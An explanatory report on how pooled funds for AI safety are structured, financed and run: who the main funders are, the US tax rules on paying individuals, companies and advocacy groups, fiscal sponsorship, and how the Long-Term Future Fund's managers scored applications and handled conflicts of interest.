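# Pooled funds for AI safety: how they are structured, paid for and run, and how they differ from institutional grant programmes

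## What is a pooled fund, and who finances AI safety work?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the loss of human control. Non-profits, universities and independent researchers do much of this work, and they depend on donations to fund it. One way to donate is through a pooled fund, which combines gifts from several donors and has someone else choose the grants, much as an investment fund has a manager pick shares for many savers.

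Suppose a software engineer gives $1,000 to the Transformative AI Fund, which opened in August 2026 as the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. The money goes to EA Funds, a family of funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good. The fund pools the donation with other people's gifts and a seed grant of about $1 million. Lowe Lundin, the fund's full-time head, takes applications from anyone who wants to start something new and expects most grants to stay below $150,000. The engineer's $1,000 helps pay for whatever the fund supports rather than for a particular project. The engineer can look up the results in a public database and in quarterly reports, the first of which EA Funds has promised before the end of 2026.

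A donation's route to a grantee depends on four decisions: who gives, who chooses the grantees, who holds the money in the meantime, and who pays for the work of choosing. Here anyone may give, the fund's staff choose, and the charity behind EA Funds holds the money. Lundin draws a salary, and somebody has to check applicants and send payments, so a fund must either keep a percentage of donations or find the money elsewhere. In return, donors can support grants that would be awkward to make alone. According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Funds* entry, gifts to individuals and small speculative projects would not normally be tax-deductible, but a donation to the fund that supports them is deductible in some jurisdictions.

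### Arrangements that resemble a pooled fund

Change the answer to one of the four and the arrangement becomes something else, often under a similar name.

On a funding platform, donors share information but each keeps control of their own money. Lightcone Commons, which the non-profit founder Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, collects applications, recruits people to evaluate them, and calculates how funders who like the same project should split the cost. Each funder still chooses their own grants. Manifund, a smaller platform launched in 2023, publishes proposals and lets donors fund the ones they like.

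A regranting programme gives personal budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who make grants at their own discretion. Manifund's donors can give to a regrantor instead of choosing a project themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for a few wealthy donors, runs the field's largest regranting programme. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), about 40 SFF regrantors each hold $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants between rounds, about $20 million in all.

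A donor adviser recommends where to give, but the client makes the decision. Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies for people who give at least $1 million a year, and most of the money it moves goes through recommendations to these clients. It also runs private pooled funds for donors of more than $100,000. For everyone else it had the Emerging Challenges Fund, which it is now closing. Longview reported that the fund took $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, which is about $690 each.

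The donor-advised fund causes the most confusion because, despite its name, it is not a pooled fund. It is an account at a charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction at once, and recommends grants later, possibly years later. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, called these accounts "a scandal" in a July 2026 debate with Alexander Berger, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich argued that the law sets no minimum annual payout and that the host charity earns fees for as long as it holds the money. Berger was less troubled, and put the average payout near 20 percent a year, compared with the 5 percent typical of private foundations. Reich replied that the industry publishes averages but no figures for individual accounts, so some accounts may empty within a few years while others hold their money for a lifetime. In either case, the donor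 still has to decide where the money goes next, and a pooled fund is one option.

An institutional grant programme spends an institution's own budget on grants chosen by its staff or through peer review. The biggest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Berger runs. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

### Cases that strain the definitions

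SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give. For most purposes it had one donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Tallinn as the only Funder of that year's round. Moskovitz joined in 2026, and of the $63.13 million recommended in the main round, Tallinn is funding $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names three funders, Tallinn, the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation, so Manifund is mistaken in describing the 2026 round as the first SFF round for more than one funder.

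The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has two funders, but their money is not mixed. SFF publishes a separate amount for each funder. Palisade Research, for example, gets $482,000 from Tallinn and $1,360,000 from Moskovitz. The funders also make the final decision on grants. When SFF withdrew one recommendation in October 2026, it announced that the funders would not pay the remainder of the grant. SFF therefore pools only the evaluation. It was closer to an institutional programme with guest judges when it had a single funder, and is now closer to a platform.

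Lightcone Commons is designed as a platform, with no common pot, but a funder there can adopt an evaluator's entire list without reading any applications. That funder delegates as fully as a donor to a pooled fund does, but can see the resulting grants and withdraw before the round closes. Pooled funds can also give through the platform. The Long-Term Future Fund and its offshoot, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, each put about $2 million into the first round, so a small donor's gift may have passed through a pooled fund and then the platform before reaching a researcher.

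A pooled fund is not necessarily open or independent. The AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023, fits the definition. It gathered more than $10 million from several donors, and an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the donors as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a handful of philanthropic partners, so the companies were paying for research on the kind of model they build. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin is called a fund but is not yet pooled. One investor, Jan Beckers, has committed €50 million, and the fund is inviting co-funders.

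Coefficient Giving, the clearest example of an institutional programme, now recruits outside donors who give more than $250,000 a year and sorts its grants into named funds. For those donors, it works much like a pooled fund. This report still classes it as an institutional programme because one couple supplies most of its budget.

### The main funders, 2025 and 2026

The figures in the table below come from the Manifund digest as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is a funder that seeks donations, and it appears in its own list. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents working on AI safety.

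| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Accepts donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Institutional programme | $409M | $1B | 75 | Yes, above $250,000 a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser with its own funds | $60M | $200M | 18 | Yes, above $100,000 for private funds |
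| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit grantmaker | $30M | $100M | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for larger donors | Not given | $100M | 12 | Yes, from donors it approves |
| SFF | Shared evaluation for a few funders | $35M | $64M | 10 | No stated policy |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform | $0 | $45M | 2 | Yes, roughly $50,000 and up |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent grants | about $15M | $40M | 1 | No formal route |
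| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | 2 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Training body that also makes grants | $0 | $11M | 1 | No |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | One investor's programme | Not given | about $10M | 2 | Invites co-funders |
| Manifund | Platform with regrantors | $6M | $8M | 2 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Pooled fund | $1.2M (as Long-Term Future Fund) | $4M | 1 | Yes, any size |

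Many of these numbers are guesses, and some are less reliable than they look. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from $130 million in grants that it was finalising in June, and by November the foundation still hadn't published a list of grantees. Coefficient's $1 billion is what it plans to allocate to catastrophic risks in general, not just AI, so the jump from $409 million probably overstates the growth. SFF's figure, however, leaves out three smaller rounds whose results had not yet been reported.

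Some money also appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. Manifund notes that such overlaps hardly affect the overall picture, which is true of the total, but they can matter for the small rows. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sent $2.77 million through its Manifund account in the first ten months of 2026, when the whole platform moved $7.05 million. If the platform's total includes that account, as it appears to, nearly two fifths of it came from another fund in the table. The donors overlap as well. Moskovitz funds Coefficient, pays for nearly half of SFF's main round and helps fund Lightcone Commons, as does Tallinn.

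Only the funds in the last two rows are clearly open to someone with a few hundred dollars to give. Together they gave $7.2 million in 2025, or 1.8 percent of Coefficient's figure. On the 2026 estimates they would give $12 million, or 1.2 percent, though that may be too high, since no grant from the Transformative AI Fund had become public by November. The Long-Term Future Fund gave unusually little in 2025, compared with $5 million to $6 million annually in the past. But even at that earlier pace, and with Longview's public fund added, the open funds would have given about 3 percent as much as Coefficient. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a single grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund gave away just under $35 million in its nine years.

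### Why new funds appeared in 2026

Lightcone Commons, the Transformative AI Fund and the GTR fund all opened between July and September 2026. EA Funds says its motive is a bet that a great deal of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations ready to use it. Like nearly everyone, it relies on a single estimate of the amount, from Nan Ransohoff's May 2026 essay *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Ransohoff calculated that AI fortunes would add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to spend.

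Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, started with the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in a company then worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth, which added about $90 billion, assuming they owned 13 percent of a $900 billion company. Anthropic's employees, whose charitable gifts of shares the company matches, added perhaps $60 billion. The total is $370 billion, and spending a tenth of it each year gives $37 billion. For the upper figure, Ransohoff assumed that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15 percent a year.

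All of this money is for philanthropy of every kind, and Ransohoff expects only the early spending to lean towards AI risk. Nearly 60 percent of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has its own staff and does not need a pooled fund. Pooled funds are better suited to the employees, most of whom will not set up foundations. Ransohoff puts their share of the money at about 30 percent, although the essay's figures make it 16. If they gave away a tenth of the smaller amount each year, that would still be $6 billion, several times the table's total. Coefficient's grants average about $1 million, and at that size giving away $50 billion a year would take 50,000 grants, which is why Ransohoff calls for new allocators that do not depend on one source of capital.

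In the debate that Asterisk published, Berger accepted the estimate as an order of magnitude but stressed that it depends on the share prices of two volatile companies. Reich doubted the spending rate, saying that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield roughly $4 billion to $6 billion instead of $37 billion. But Reich also thought the estimate could be too low, since people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have a reason to spend before it does. The spending rate affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, and no one has evidence yet on how these donors will behave. Ben Morton Wright, founder of the consultancy Global Philanthropic, said in the Spear's article *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* that there was no hard evidence so far of billions being committed.

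Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders' pledge came to $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. That is less than Ransohoff's method would predict, because the figure implies that the founders held about 9 percent of the company rather than 13. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Astralis, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, refuses contributions from major AI companies and their employees. It is hard to tell from outside whether any of the new wealth has already reached the funds that opened in 2026. Lightcone Commons expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million, but its site no longer shows how much most of the funders are contributing.

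## How does a donation legally reach a researcher or an organisation?

The engineer who gives $1,000 to the Transformative AI Fund is legally giving it to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that runs EA Funds. The fund is a pot of money inside that charity. Lundin recommends a grant, and CEA checks it and sends the payment. CEA's status as a US charity determines what it may pay for. If the same $1,000 came from a family foundation or a donor-advised fund, different rules would apply, and some researchers could not receive it.

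### Public charities and private foundations

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code covers organisations with charitable, scientific or educational purposes. They pay no tax on most of their income, and their donors can deduct gifts. *EO operational requirements*, a guide from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), classifies each of these organisations as a public charity or a private foundation. A private foundation typically gets its money from a few sources, and a family or small group controls it. It is less open to public scrutiny than a public charity, so it faces tighter restrictions and extra taxes. The IRS presumes that an organisation is a private foundation unless it applies to be a public charity and qualifies.

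Some organisations, such as universities and hospitals, qualify as public charities because of the type of institution they are. Others have to show that they have public support, and the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* gives two tests, both measured over five years. Under the first, at least a third of the organisation's support must come from public contributions, although 10 percent can be enough if other facts also indicate public support. The second suits charities that also earn money from their charitable work. More than a third of their support must come from contributions and these earnings combined, and no more than a third from investments and unrelated business. A charity with thousands of donors can pass fairly easily, but one that depends on a single wealthy donor may struggle.

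The distinction matters most when the money goes out again. A private foundation can pay a public charity freely, but for most other organisations it must exercise "expenditure responsibility" or pay a tax on the grant. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out what that involves:

- Before paying, the foundation looks into the grantee's history and managers.
- The grantee signs a commitment to repay misspent money, keep records, and not use the grant for lobbying or elections.
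- The grantee reports each year on how it spent the money.
- The foundation reports the grant to the IRS on its own annual return.

The IRS is strict about reporting grants. One foundation left a grant off its return and corrected the mistake in an amended return after the deadline, and the IRS still ruled that the grant was taxable.

### Donor-advised funds and restricted gifts

A donor-advised fund belongs to a public charity (the sponsoring organisation), but Congress has placed limits on it much like those on a private foundation. Under the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), the sponsoring organisation owes a 20 percent tax on any payment from the fund to an individual. The same tax applies to a payment for a non-charitable purpose, and to a payment made without expenditure responsibility unless the recipient is a public charity or another donor-advised fund. A manager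 who knowingly approves any of these payments owes a further tax of 5 percent, up to $10,000.

A pooled fund avoids these limits because its donors have no say over grants. The statute defines a donor-advised fund as one that a charity owns and controls, that it identifies by reference to particular donors' contributions, and that at least one donor expects to advise because they are a donor. Someone who sends $1,000 to the Transformative AI Fund doesn't expect to advise it. A large donor who joins the grant committee might. If that turned the fund into a donor-advised fund, it could no longer pay individuals.

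The Treasury and the IRS proposed regulations on this point in November 2023 but, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* (2026), had not finalised them by May 2026. The draft rules would let a donor sit on a committee of three or more people if the charity chose the donor by objective criteria, no more than a third of the members were related to one another, and the donor was not a significant contributor to the fund. The last condition would exclude the donors most likely to want a seat. The Council, which represents foundations, warns that the draft could also classify funds as donor-advised that nobody now regards that way.

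Donors to a pooled fund can still limit how the host charity uses their money by making a restricted gift, which the charity may spend only on a stated purpose. EA Funds became part of CEA in 2025. Under the terms set out in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, donations to each fund would remain restricted to that fund's grants, and CEA could not move them to its other projects.

Giving through an intermediary can weaken this protection. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund collects some donations through Every.org, a donation website that is itself a charity. Legally, the donor gives to Every.org, which must pass the money on without restriction, even if the donor requested a particular use. The donor relies on the fund's host to honour that request. Every.org also collects donations for the Transformative AI Fund, where the same limit presumably applies.

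### The position in the UK

English charity law does not divide charities into public charities and private foundations. A charity must have charitable purposes and serve the public benefit, whoever finances it. Effective Ventures, which housed EA Funds before the merger, had a British arm, which Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* lists as a charitable company registered in 2012. Tax relief is the main reason to have a charity in each country. The Transformative AI Fund, for example, sends British and Dutch donors to Giving What We Can, a partner organisation through which they can claim tax relief.

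### Four kinds of recipient

The table gives the US position for the recipients that matter most in AI safety.

| Recipient | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund | Public charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public charity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual researcher | Yes, but grants for study or similar work need a selection procedure that the IRS has approved | No | Yes, for charitable work |
| For-profit company | Only for charitable purposes, with expenditure responsibility or as a charitable investment | Only for charitable purposes, with expenditure responsibility; many sponsors refuse | Yes, for charitable purposes |
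| Advocacy organisation under 501(c)(4) | With expenditure responsibility, and not for lobbying | With expenditure responsibility, and not for lobbying | Yes, for charitable purposes and within its own lobbying limits |

Paying a US charity is the simplest case, because the payer mainly has to confirm that the recipient is a public charity and not a private foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells successful charities to expect payment within about 20 business days, plus one to three months if a donor-advised fund has to do its own checks. Paying a foreign charity takes more work. A private foundation can either obtain a formal finding that the charity is equivalent to a US public charity or exercise expenditure responsibility.

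A private foundation that wants to fund an individual researcher's study, travel or similar work must first get the IRS to approve its selection procedure. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* requires the foundation to choose from a broad enough group, use criteria related to the grant's purpose, and plan how it will check that the work was done. Nobody on the selection committee may stand to gain from the choice. The foundation submits the procedure on a form and may treat it as approved if it hears nothing for 45 days, though the IRS can object later.

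The foundation also cannot get round this by giving the money to a charity with instructions to pay a particular person, because the charity must choose the recipient completely independently. A public charity, by contrast, can pay a researcher directly if the work is charitable, which is why pooled funds have been useful to people without an employer. The EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists individuals first among the recipients the fund supports.

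**A for-profit company** can receive charitable money, but only for charitable work. The IRS's *Grants to noncharitable organizations* describes two main ways a private foundation can provide it. The foundation can make a program-related investment, which is made chiefly for a charitable purpose rather than for profit. It can also make a grant if the company keeps the money in a separate fund for charitable purposes and the foundation exercises expenditure responsibility.

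Charities differ in their willingness to fund for-profit entities. The fiscal sponsor SparkWell told a reader in the discussion under *Announcing SparkWell* that, as a 501(c)(3), it could not directly support them. Manifund is also a 501(c)(3) and supports them regularly. Its post *Why self fund your regranting* describes a $400,000 investment in the company Equistamp and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch, both arranged by Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Any proceeds normally return to the regrantor's Manifund account for further grants. The IRS guidance suggests that such support is not banned outright, and that charities differ in how much checking they are willing to do.

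SFF recommends grants but does not make them. When it recommends a grant to a company, the money comes from SFC, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) whose main client is Jaan Tallinn. SFC takes no shares in return. SFF normally limits these recommendations to companies in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Background checks take one to three months.

**An advocacy organisation** may be a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby much more freely than a charity but cannot offer donors a charitable deduction. A private foundation or donor-advised fund can pay for such a group's research or public education, but not its lobbying, because the commitment the group signs rules that out. Public charities have more freedom, within limits. Ashgro's *FAQs* explain that this charity, which hosts AI safety projects, can never support a candidate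 for office and can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation, though it can host non-partisan policy research.

Donors who fund unrestricted advocacy therefore have to give without a tax deduction. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 in general support for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research charity. General support leaves the recipient free to lobby, so the money presumably came from outside Tallinn's charitable accounts.

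### What a fiscal sponsor does

A researcher who cannot take money directly from a donor-advised fund can be supported by one through a fiscal sponsor. In the most common arrangement, called Model A, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor. Ashgro, for instance, is a public charity that receives the money from the donor-advised fund and employs the project's leader on a salary. It also handles the accounts, contracts and tax filings, in exchange for a percentage of the project's income.

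Under Model C, the project remains independent of the sponsor and receives grants from it, as in the programme that FAS, a science policy non-profit, runs for new projects. The project still owns its work when the arrangement ends. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Do you really know what ‘fiscal sponsorship’ is?*, the project's founder may also have the right to leave and ask the sponsor to transfer any remaining money to another qualified non-profit.

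Under either model, the sponsor has to do more than pass the money on. The Council on Foundations' *FAQ* says that grantmakers may treat a grant to a fiscal sponsor like any other grant to a public charity, but must check that the sponsor is not "simply a conduit for the grant". The sponsor therefore has power over the project, and must be able to refuse an expense that is not charitable, even when the donor and the researcher both want it.

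Many projects in SFF's 2025 results rely on these arrangements. The results list a "Receiving Charity" for each recommendation, which is often not the organisation that applied. Ashgro appears eight times, for projects including AI Safety Camp and the research group CORAL. Its recommended funding totals about $1.6 million, counting half of one grant that it splits with another charity. Players Philanthropy Fund receives money for three projects and the Hack Foundation for two, including $1,635,000 recommended for the AI Policy Institute. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind Lightcone Commons, receives money for its own work and for four projects it hosts, including research by John Wentworth and David Lorell.

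Individuals must have an agreement with a sponsor before applying to SFF, so they do the paperwork without knowing whether they will get a grant. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone Infrastructure's earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, let people apply without a sponsor, and Hack Club Bank would sponsor those who succeeded.

### Three ways to set up a fund

A fund can operate inside a larger charity, as EA Funds does, so that a small team doesn't have to run a charity of its own. Before the merger, according to Parikh and colleagues, EA Funds had only two full-time employees for a turnover of at least $10 million a year, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors.

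The drawback is that the fund depends on its host's timetable and capacity. CEA and Effective Ventures stopped processing new grant recommendations in June and July 2025 while they separated. Afterwards, EA Funds announced that the Long-Term Future Fund would give priority to US and UK charities "for operational reasons". It said individuals could still apply but should expect to wait longer, which was awkward because the fund had specialised in supporting them.

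Manifund's public platform belongs to its own charity, legally named Manifold for Charity. Manifund can pay charities and individuals, and companies after further checks. It publishes every grant with the regrantor's reasons, and advises people with projects that shouldn't be made public to approach other funders. It keeps the right to veto any grant but says it will strongly defer to regrantors. Donors who give to a regrantor have no veto, according to Manifund's *Ways to give*.

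Manifund's newer offer is harder to classify. Someone with at least $50,000 to give can become a "self-funded regrantor", paying into a Manifund account and choosing the grants personally. Manifund promotes this as a way to support individuals whom a donor-advised fund could not pay directly. But when a charity controls an account that holds one donor's money, and that donor advises on the grants, the account looks a lot like a donor-advised fund as the statute defines it. Manifund's power to veto grants does not distinguish the account, since the sponsor of a donor-advised fund has the same power. The statute exempts payments to the sponsoring organisation itself, so much may depend on whether the researcher's work is legally Manifund's own project, which the unfinished regulations leave uncertain.

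Lightcone Commons pairs a non-profit with a limited liability company (LLC). The non-profit receives charitable donations and passes them on, while the LLC signs contracts with recipients that are not charities. If an individual's work qualifies as charitable, Lightcone also provides fiscal sponsorship. Funders can also bypass both bodies and pay from their own foundation, donor-advised fund or bank account, and each can decide which kinds of recipient it is legally able to support. One funder's restrictions therefore don't bind the others, and no funder can block another's grant. Lightcone can still refuse to handle a payment itself, and Habryka warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible.

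### Legal risk at the Long-Term Future Fund

Parikh, who was managing the Long-Term Future Fund when it closed in 2026, cited legal friction as one reason for leaving. Most of the fund's grants were well within what CEA could do, but many that most excited Parikh went to individuals or companies, or to work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for CEA, and some also put the reputations of CEA and the wider effective altruism movement at risk. Over the years, Parikh began to take CEA's constraints into account when deciding which grants to consider at all.

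A public charity can legally make nearly all of these grants, so the range of grants narrowed less because of legal prohibitions than because of the difficulty of making each one safe. This is a bigger concern for a host like CEA, where a grant that goes wrong could also endanger its conferences, local groups and online forum, than for a charity that exists only to make risky grants. Parikh published no list of the grants the fund avoided, so it is impossible to tell how much good work went unfunded. However, the 2025 notice that put charities ahead of individuals is consistent with this account.

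Parikh did not blame CEA and called the trade-off reasonable for the charity, but did not want to keep making it. Other managers of the fund seemed to feel the same way. The Transformative AI Fund can still make such grants, and Parikh understood that CEA was working on ways to handle them more smoothly. Some of the former managers now make grants through Lightcone Commons, where difficult grants no longer have to pass through CEA.

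## How do appointed fund managers and regrantors choose grants?

A public charity can legally pay for almost any charitable project, so the people who run the fund make most of the choices. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers left an unusually full record of how they choose. Over nine years they published their scoring system, a draft policy on conflicts of interest, and disguised versions of applications they narrowly accepted or rejected.

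### From one manager to a committee

CEA launched the fund in February 2017 with a single manager, Nick Beckstead, whose main job was at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The plan was for him to use the fund for good grants he came across that Open Philanthropy could not make, which would take little extra work. By mid-2018 the fund held over $1 million and had made one grant, of about $14,000. People on the EA Forum complained that the money was being held in cash, that there was no schedule for spending it, and that CEA kept promising updates that never came. They also noticed that CEA's website described a fund for new organisations, although Beckstead had no time to vet small new projects and rarely considered unsolicited proposals.

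Beckstead allocated the whole balance that July and stepped down. In a statement printed in CEA's *EA Funds* (2018), Beckstead said that Open Philanthropy's budget for this work had grown faster than expected, which left few good grants that it could not make itself. The fund needed managers who could give it more time and who had no other way to make most of their grants. CEA also worried that choosing managers only from Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell narrowed the range of views guiding the grants. It announced new management teams in October 2018.

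Committee members were volunteers with other jobs. When the funds' committees changed membership the next year, EA Funds (2019) reported that the committee chairs and CEA had agreed on the new appointments after consulting existing members and outside advisers. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) described an early round in which the committee took applications for a month, then reopened for two more weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Members voted independently, then agreed on a final list through discussion.

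Asya Bergal, who joined the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020 and became its chair in February 2021, replaced its three application rounds a year with rolling applications. This increased the managers' workload. Her *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) reports that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The success rate rose from 16 to 30 percent.

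But they were still volunteers or part-timers, generally working three to ten hours a week. They discussed applications together less, and for most applications one manager investigated and Bergal reviewed their work. Bergal said the fund went from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". EA Funds reported that the fund had made more than 820 grants by the time it closed in 2026, at an average of roughly $42,000.

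### One application, step by step

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of invented but representative applications. In one, a gifted applicant with a recent master's degree in machine learning asks for $75,000 to spend nine months working with a senior researcher on safety evaluations, which are tests of what a model can and will do.

The graduate fills in a form that asks for a CV and an account of how the project would help. An initial screening removes applications that are out of scope or clearly too weak, which at one point was about 40 percent of them. Each remaining application goes to a "principal investigator", one of the fund managers, who weighs the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost. The investigator may ask outside experts for an opinion, on condition that they keep the application confidential, and then scores the project from -5 to +5. Other managers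 may add their own scores, normally within five days. The application succeeds if the average score is above the fund's threshold.

Suppose the investigator gives the graduate 3 and a colleague gives 2.4, for an average of 2.7. The graduate would have been funded in June 2023, when the threshold was 2.5, but rejected in August, when the managers had raised it to 2.9 because donations were short. Before November 2022, an average just above 2.0 was enough. Applicants never saw the threshold change, but for a borderline project it could matter as much as the proposal.

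The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), the offshoot that adopted the same scoring scale, describes the steps that follow approval in *Our grantmaking process*. Other reviewers check points outside the managers' expertise, chiefly charity law, and nearly all approved grants pass. An administrator then has the applicant sign the paperwork. The ARM Fund no longer invites applications, and its managers look for projects themselves.

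The ARM Fund lists the considerations its managers share when scoring applications, but doesn't give them weights. The managers look for a clear account of how the work would reduce risk, a good track record, and a use for more money. They accept a high chance of failure if success would be valuable enough, and they consider what they might learn from a grant. For example, when the Long-Term Future Fund first paid Robert Miles to make videos explaining AI safety, other funders doubted that such videos were worth supporting, and the fund's managers wanted to find out whether they were. The ARM Fund's managers also try to screen out projects that could do harm, for example by speeding up AI development or making a dangerous system look safe.

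This process doesn't produce an estimate of good done per dollar. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* describes expected value (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability) as an aid to judgement that managers may not calculate for every grant. One Long-Term Future Fund manager once suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would count as 100 micro-dooms. By 2025 the same manager had concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses. The scores were not precise rankings either, because managers were estimating whether a project would clear the funding bar and took less care over the exact number when the answer was obvious.

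An applicant's chances depended partly on which manager investigated the application. In a question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), the manager Adam Gleave doubted that many people do great work outside an organisation and wanted a compelling reason why an applicant could not join one. His fellow manager Bergal was keener on independent researchers, because there were too few jobs for the people who deserved them. The fund wanted managers who disagreed in this way.

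Voting evened out these differences less than the rules suggest. A manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund with much the same procedure, said that only about two people usually voted and that the outcome usually matched the investigator's recommendation.

### Where the line fell

To make the 2023 list, Parikh ranked six months of real applications by average score and added up their costs from the top down. Parikh and a fellow manager, Linchuan Zhang, then drew applications at random from each part of the ranking, and Zhang altered and blended them to hide the applicants' identities. The list shows what additional grants the fund would have made at each level of income.

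| Money available for six months | Threshold | A project that becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not given | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer scientist to study how advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | A Spanish translation of a well-known series of essays on AI ($15,000) |
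| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A communications firm to train staff at organisations concerned with the long-term future ($58,000) |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | Travel to present a paper that the managers did not think especially useful ($2,000) |

The fund was aiming for $5 million but could count on only about $1 million. Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted six to twelve months of support for research. A mentor might be excited about the project, but the managers were not. The applicant would show signs of interest and above-average ability, "but nothing exceptional". Zhang thought the median applicant of this kind fell just above the old threshold of 2.0 and a little below 2.5.

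In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more disguised cases that it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. The requests ranged from $6,000 to $175,000. The smallest would let someone with a full-time job spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs, and the largest would fund three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave. One applicant wanted $25,000 to finish a book on international law and catastrophic AI risk. Another wanted $50,000 to build an AI safety community in Southeast Asia, which they had already grown from 20 members to more than 250.

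These applicants look much stronger than Zhang's promising graduates. Several had published in major journals or at major conferences, and one had advised government agencies. The bar for funding seems to have risen, either because the fund had less money or because better people were applying. The comparison is rough because the managers rewrote the details of every case. They also did not reveal which of the nine were funded, so the cases show roughly where the bar was but not why a particular project met or missed it.

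### When the manager knows the applicant

AI safety is a small field, and a manager who works in it will often know the applicants. In February 2020 the fund's managers posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy on the EA Forum, titled *Request for Feedback*. A manager would withdraw from the decision if the applicant was a close relative, a current partner, or a partner from the past year. Managers who lived with an applicant could still vote, but would have to disclose this publicly if the grant went ahead. A close friendship, which the draft put at around four hours a month together, would require disclosure but not withdrawal, and an ordinary friendship would require neither.

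Several readers found this policy too lax. One argued that withdrawing does little harm, because the other managers can still approve the grant and the manager who withdraws can still tell them about the applicant. The manager who had drafted the policy replied that usually only one or two people on the committee knew enough to judge a given project, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. The whole committee could spend no more than about an hour on each grant. If the expert withdrew, the others would either drop a good project or vote based on how much they trusted the expert, which would hide the conflict without removing it.

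The reply is persuasive about how the committee worked, but it is also an argument against having such a small, busy committee. A later working version of EA Funds' internal policy instead told managers to withdraw by default from decisions about close friends, close colleagues and housemates, though they could still give information as a referee would. If nobody else could judge the application, the fund would try to pass it to another funder, and would accept an evaluation from a manager with a conflict of interest as a last resort. These rules gave managers less chance to favour their friends, but public disclosure became optional, which made any favouritism harder for donors to notice.

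### Should grantmakers be part-time experts or full-time staff?

Parikh still defends the idea behind the committee, which was to rely on people who spend most of their time doing the kind of work the fund pays for. Parikh thinks the field mainly lacks people who notice important things that others have missed, rather than hours for reading applications, and that someone who processes applications all day has little time to develop that kind of insight. A researcher who is running experiments may see at once that a proposal repeats a failed idea, or that an obscure proposal deserves money.

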